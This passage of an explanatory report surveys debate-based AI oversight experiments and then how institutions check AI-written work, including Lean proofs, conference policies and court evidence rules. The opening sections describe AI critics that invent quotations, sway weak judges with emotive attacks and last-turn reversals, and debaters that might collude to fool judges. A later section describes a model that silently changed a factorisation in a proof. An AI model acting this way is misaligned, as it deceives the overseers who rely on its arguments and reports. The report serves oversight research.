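Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, but Kenton and colleagues found them useful in training when the judge was very weak. They weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Replies made no difference with the normal judge.

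The results conflict on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn was no better than having none, but in Arcadia Alignment's tests an untrained critic did as well as an optimised one. One possible reason is that a solver can learn to get past a fixed critic over a long training run, but not when the best of 20 drafts is picked.

### When the critic beats the judge

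In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge. The critic condemned nearly every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer format, the critic would first call a solution correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

A solver can improve while the judge gets worse, because training compares a model's attempts with one another, so only the difference in reward matters. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a right solution still gets twice the reward on average. The solver stops learning only when the critic makes the judge equally likely to reject right and wrong solutions.

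Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of their problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The Google DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models, and adjusted all of the models' parameters.

The word limits probably matter at least as much. Without them, the Google DeepMind critic also overwhelmed the judge, and Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training. Both experiments indicate that a critic rewarded only for winning will exploit a weak judge, and in one of them the researchers found a workable restraint.

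In a smaller experiment that failed more completely, Guan and Hou (2026, *When Debate Fails*) trained models on prover-estimator debate, in which one AI assigns probabilities to the parts of the other's argument. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can find. But their models had only about a billion parameters, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about more capable systems.

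### How much a few wrong verdicts can cost

In theory, debaters may still learn poorly from a judge that is usually right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance what the judge will accept. They have to learn it from the verdict after each debate, and they never see the true answer.

The researchers construct problems on which the best possible learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong, every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. With *d* = 10, a judge that is wrong 1% of the time could therefore leave the learner wrong 10% of the time, give or take a constant factor.

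These are worst cases, and mathematics problems may be much easier. Still, they weaken the hope that, with enough debates, a judge who is right somewhat more often than not can train an honest model. Lechner and colleagues also found problems that opposing debaters can never learn to solve but cooperating debaters can learn after a few mistakes, so making debaters compete isn't always the best way to use a judge.

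### What carries over to human judges

All of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, which make the critic's job easier. A critic can point to a wrong step in a calculation or an input that breaks a program, but an objection to a research plan may itself be a matter of opinion. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on tasks without checkable answers.

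Even in mathematics, the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. The answer could be right even if the critic found a real flaw in the reasoning, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself. That is far more work than checking the one small step that would remain if the debate narrowed the disagreement.

AI judges are also similar to the debaters in design and training data, and people may have different weaknesses. A person probably wouldn't be fooled by a solution with the judge's approval written into it, but might tire after reading many proofs. Results from people don't fully carry over to AI judges either, since the debates that helped human judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues did little for most of the AI judges.

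Using an AI judge doesn't remove human error if the AI learned from human verdicts. A judge retrained on them, like the GPT-4-Turbo judge, could learn people's shared misconceptions along with their good judgement. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that both the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic see systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

If people only audit the results, they need to judge far fewer debates. An auditor who reads 200 random transcripts has an 87% chance of seeing a trick at least once if it appears in 1% of debates. The auditor would have noticed the impersonation almost at once, without knowing any mathematics. A subtle false step in a proof could appear just as often and go unnoticed, because the auditor would have to recognise that it was false.

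Auditors also can't assume that the two AIs are really competing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debaters that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, and therefore propose starting debate training before a model is able or inclined to collude in this way.

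## What can institutions check when they cannot tell who wrote a text?

An institution that stops trying to find out who wrote a text can still check the work, test whether the person who submitted it understands it, or hold someone responsible for its mistakes. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI in papers submitted for its 2027 edition, so its reviewers have no reason to work out whether AI wrote a proof. The position-paper track at NeurIPS, by contrast, ran its submissions through a detector.

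Mathematicians have had to try all of these, because AI now produces proofs faster than people can read them. *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reports that OpenAI released 712 papers on one day in October.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical proofs that a computer checks. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct. The definitions, the theorem and the proof are all code. A small program at the core of Lean checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, from a theorem that Lean has already checked or from one of a few basic axioms.

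Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, the author might define a number n as even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k. If a and b are even, the definition supplies numbers k and m with a = k + k and b = m + m. The proof then has to name a number that gives a + b when added to itself. It names k + m, and has to show that

a + b = (k + m) + (k + m)

This takes a few rearrangements, each using a rule of addition already in Lean's library. If the proof used k + m + 1 instead, the equation would fail and Lean would reject the proof. Confident prose makes no difference, so the tricks models learned for fooling a judge in debate training wouldn't help. An author can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", or slip in an extra axiom, but software can search for both.

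Formal proofs are far longer than proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's models, and that it has 17.4 million lines. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need 604 days to read it.

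### A proof that nobody had to read first

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both combine the same long list of products, but the determinant subtracts half of them and the permanent adds them all. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains why the difference matters. There is a shortcut for the determinant, so the number of additions and multiplications grows only polynomially with the size of the grid, n. The permanent has no such shortcut. Anthropic's model Claude proved that computing it takes at least

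2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. A polynomial such as n^k can be written as 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Claude found the proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. The paper is 70 pages long and the Lean version about 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic published both before any human mathematician had checked the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still considers the result certified well beyond what a journal would demand. That seems right, since Lean checks every step, while a referee can miss a false one.

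People still have to make sure that the theorem Lean checked is the one they care about. In some number systems, 1 + 1 = 0, and adding is the same as subtracting. There, the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute, so a correct theorem about the permanent has to exclude those systems. A reader who wants to know what Claude proved has to look for conditions like this in the formal statement and check how the code defines a permanent and counts operations. This is much less reading than all 73,000 lines, but the reader has to know the subject.

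### Does the formal theorem say what people meant?

Suppose the proof about even numbers used a mistaken definition, under which n is even if there is a whole number k no larger than n. Zero is always such a number, so every n would count as even. Lean would still accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, but the theorem would be worthless. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, is more concerned about such errors than about bugs in Lean itself.

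Something similar but much subtler happened with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI's AI proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI took the proof to a committee of five experts under the physicist David Gross. The committee's paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was at first a bit too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

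This check took time. On November 3, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and hoped to release the proof the following week. In a statement dated November 25, they said they had checked and reported on OpenAI's first submission. Few people could have done the work, and several more submissions were waiting. If AI companies keep releasing major proofs at this rate, institutions may run out of people who can judge the statements being proved long before they lack the computers to check the steps.

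The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on. Lean records which formal theorems a proof uses, but not whose idea a construction was. Someone who knows the literature has to work that out. Questions of authorship therefore remain even when everyone knows an AI wrote the proof.

### The written paper can still be wrong

A theorem can pass Lean's check while the paper that people read contains a mistake. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for that argument in Lean. The proof relied on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result. The claim is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the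 written proof is still wrong because its factorisation gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the Lean code needs five, so the code proves something weaker than the paper states. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve a standard type of logic puzzle. The Lean proof of that result also gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

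None of this casts doubt on the main theorems. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean shows the final theorem to be correct. Aaronson predicted that people would use small mismatches like these to dismiss valid results, and he is right to object to that. But Lean does not guarantee that an intermediate bound stated in the paper holds, so before a mathematician builds on one, somebody has to read the paper or check that bound in the code.

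Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. An expert can still compare one theorem with its formal version, as the Yang–Mills committee did.

### Most work has no proof checker

Lean's libraries have mostly covered pure mathematics. *EconCSLib* (2026) extends them to research on economics and computation. AI agents write the formal code, and people can check it through an interface. This could catch a false step in a model of an auction. But if the model assumes that bidders know exactly what an item is worth to them, Lean can show only what follows from that assumption, not whether it is true of real bidders.

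Experimental science is further from having an automated checker. *What Counts as Impact?* (Turner, 2026) quotes the biologist Ran Blekhman, who writes that anyone can now generate a plausible paper "without doing any actual research". A reviewer can check the statistics in such a paper, but they may be flawless even if the data are invented. The reliable test is to repeat the experiment, which can take longer than the original researchers claim to have spent. *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?* (Saunders, 2026) argues that AI has made checking easier mainly where a machine can test a claim against something definite. For other claims, institutions tend to judge the person making them.

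### Asking people to explain their work

Universities used to treat a dissertation as evidence that its author could do research. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports on a working paper that found AI writing in 29% of the US science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, and in none from before 2023. Many of those students may have done all the research themselves and used AI only for the prose. A committee can ask them whether they did, since it can't tell from the text.

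The STOC programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission therefore needs a video in which one of the authors explains the work. A video is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can read out a script that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question.

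Asking people live questions about their work is a better check than reading their statements about AI use or their recommendation letters. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, supports a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees test how well candidates understand their own papers, for example in a talk at the blackboard or a more mathematical interview. He doubts that statements about AI use will work, because he expects people to word them carefully or misleadingly once committees start to judge people by them. Recommendation letters are also losing their value, because many now seem to be AI-generated.

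A live question can reveal a gap in someone's understanding that remains after hours of honest checking. In 1985, when Fortnow was a student, his adviser asked him to read a difficult handwritten proof. He spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow writes that he "had nothing."

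But that question tests whether candidates understand the proof, not whether they wrote it. A candidate could pass after studying an AI's proof for a month, or do badly out of nerves despite having written every line alone. This is mostly an advantage in hiring, because a department wants someone who will understand the next problem too. The question would be less suitable for deciding who deserves a prize for the discovery.

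Live tests also take a lot of time. If a department has 300 applicants and three professors spend an hour with each, that is 900 hours. Interviewing a shortlist of ten takes only 30 hours, but the department then has to choose those ten from papers and letters, which it no longer trusts. Fortnow suggests that an AI could do the first interviews, though he suspects that departments would be uneasy about this.

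### Limiting how much people can submit

All of these checks get harder as the number of papers grows. On October 1, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, says that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October.

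The limit couldn't have prevented that. Only 21,076 people submitting two papers each would produce 42,152 submissions, so if most people were already submitting only one or two, the total can keep rising as more people submit. October's total might have been higher without the limit, but one month of data is too little to tell. STOC's limit of five papers per author hasn't kept numbers down either. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions.

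A limit on volume also applies regardless of quality. A researcher who finishes three careful papers in a month has to hold one back, while someone with two thin AI-written papers can post both. Under the faculty proposal that Fortnow supports, hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. People could still post as many papers as they liked, but a fourth wouldn't help them get a job. This seems more promising than limiting how much people can post, because it removes a reason to write thin papers.

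It would work only if many departments adopted it and told candidates in time. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a PhD student, urges institutions to announce in this hiring cycle what they will reward, without waiting for others. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Reingold (2026) agrees that the publication system needs urgent attention but warns senior colleagues that adjusting the rules will not let them avoid deeper change.

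### Making somebody answer for the work

Saunders points out that authors used to be the natural people to answer for a claim, because they had spent months on the work and knew its weak points. Someone who publishes an AI's work may know no more about it than the readers do, so a signature is no longer a sign that the signer knows the work well.

STOC tries to strengthen that responsibility by making submissions and their authors' names public before reviewers reach a decision. An author who submits five bad papers can no longer rely on confidential rejections to hide them. But this also exposes honest authors' mistakes, which harms students more than professors because students have less established reputations.

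A signature is more useful when it comes with a precise account of what the signer did. The mathematics paper *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) gives a good example. AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The author chose the questions, read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendix and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. A reader who finds an error in one of those definitions therefore knows that the author accepted responsibility for checking it. The account could be untrue, but an interviewer could test it by asking the author about one of the definitions.

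Readers can learn much less from many signatures. The reporter named on the Cleveland.com story had never read it, and the EU's exemption for human-reviewed text depends on a review that readers can't see. Suppose a proper review takes ten hours, and a signer who skips it has a 5% chance of being caught and suffering damage they would work 100 hours to avoid. The expected loss from skipping the review is five hours, so a selfish signer would sign without reading. If random audits raised the chance of being caught to 20%, the expected loss would be 20 hours and the review would be worth doing. An institution that relies on signatures therefore has to check some of the signed work itself.

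### What courts require

A court can let the other side test a witness with questions and can punish the witness for lying under oath. It can do neither with a program. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show the judge that the testimony is probably based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid that test by submitting a program's output without an expert to explain it.

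Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding such output to the same standard, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the normal rulemaking timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

Rule 707 concerns whether a machine's output is reliable, so it helps only when everyone knows that the evidence came from a machine. Courts need a different rule for cases where a party passes off an AI-generated recording as real. At present, Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is genuine, and a witness who recognises the voice on a recording may be enough. Under a draft addition, Rule 901(c), the party challenging the item would first have to produce evidence that AI had fabricated it. The other party would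 then have to show that the item was more likely genuine than not. In 2025 the judiciary's advisory committee on evidence held this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment.

The first step would stop a politician from getting a genuine recording excluded just by calling it a deepfake. But it would also make it hard for someone who appears in a convincing fake to get it excluded if they can offer little except a denial. The second step could hurt honest parties, since someone who has only a screenshot of a real message may be unable to show that it is probably genuine.
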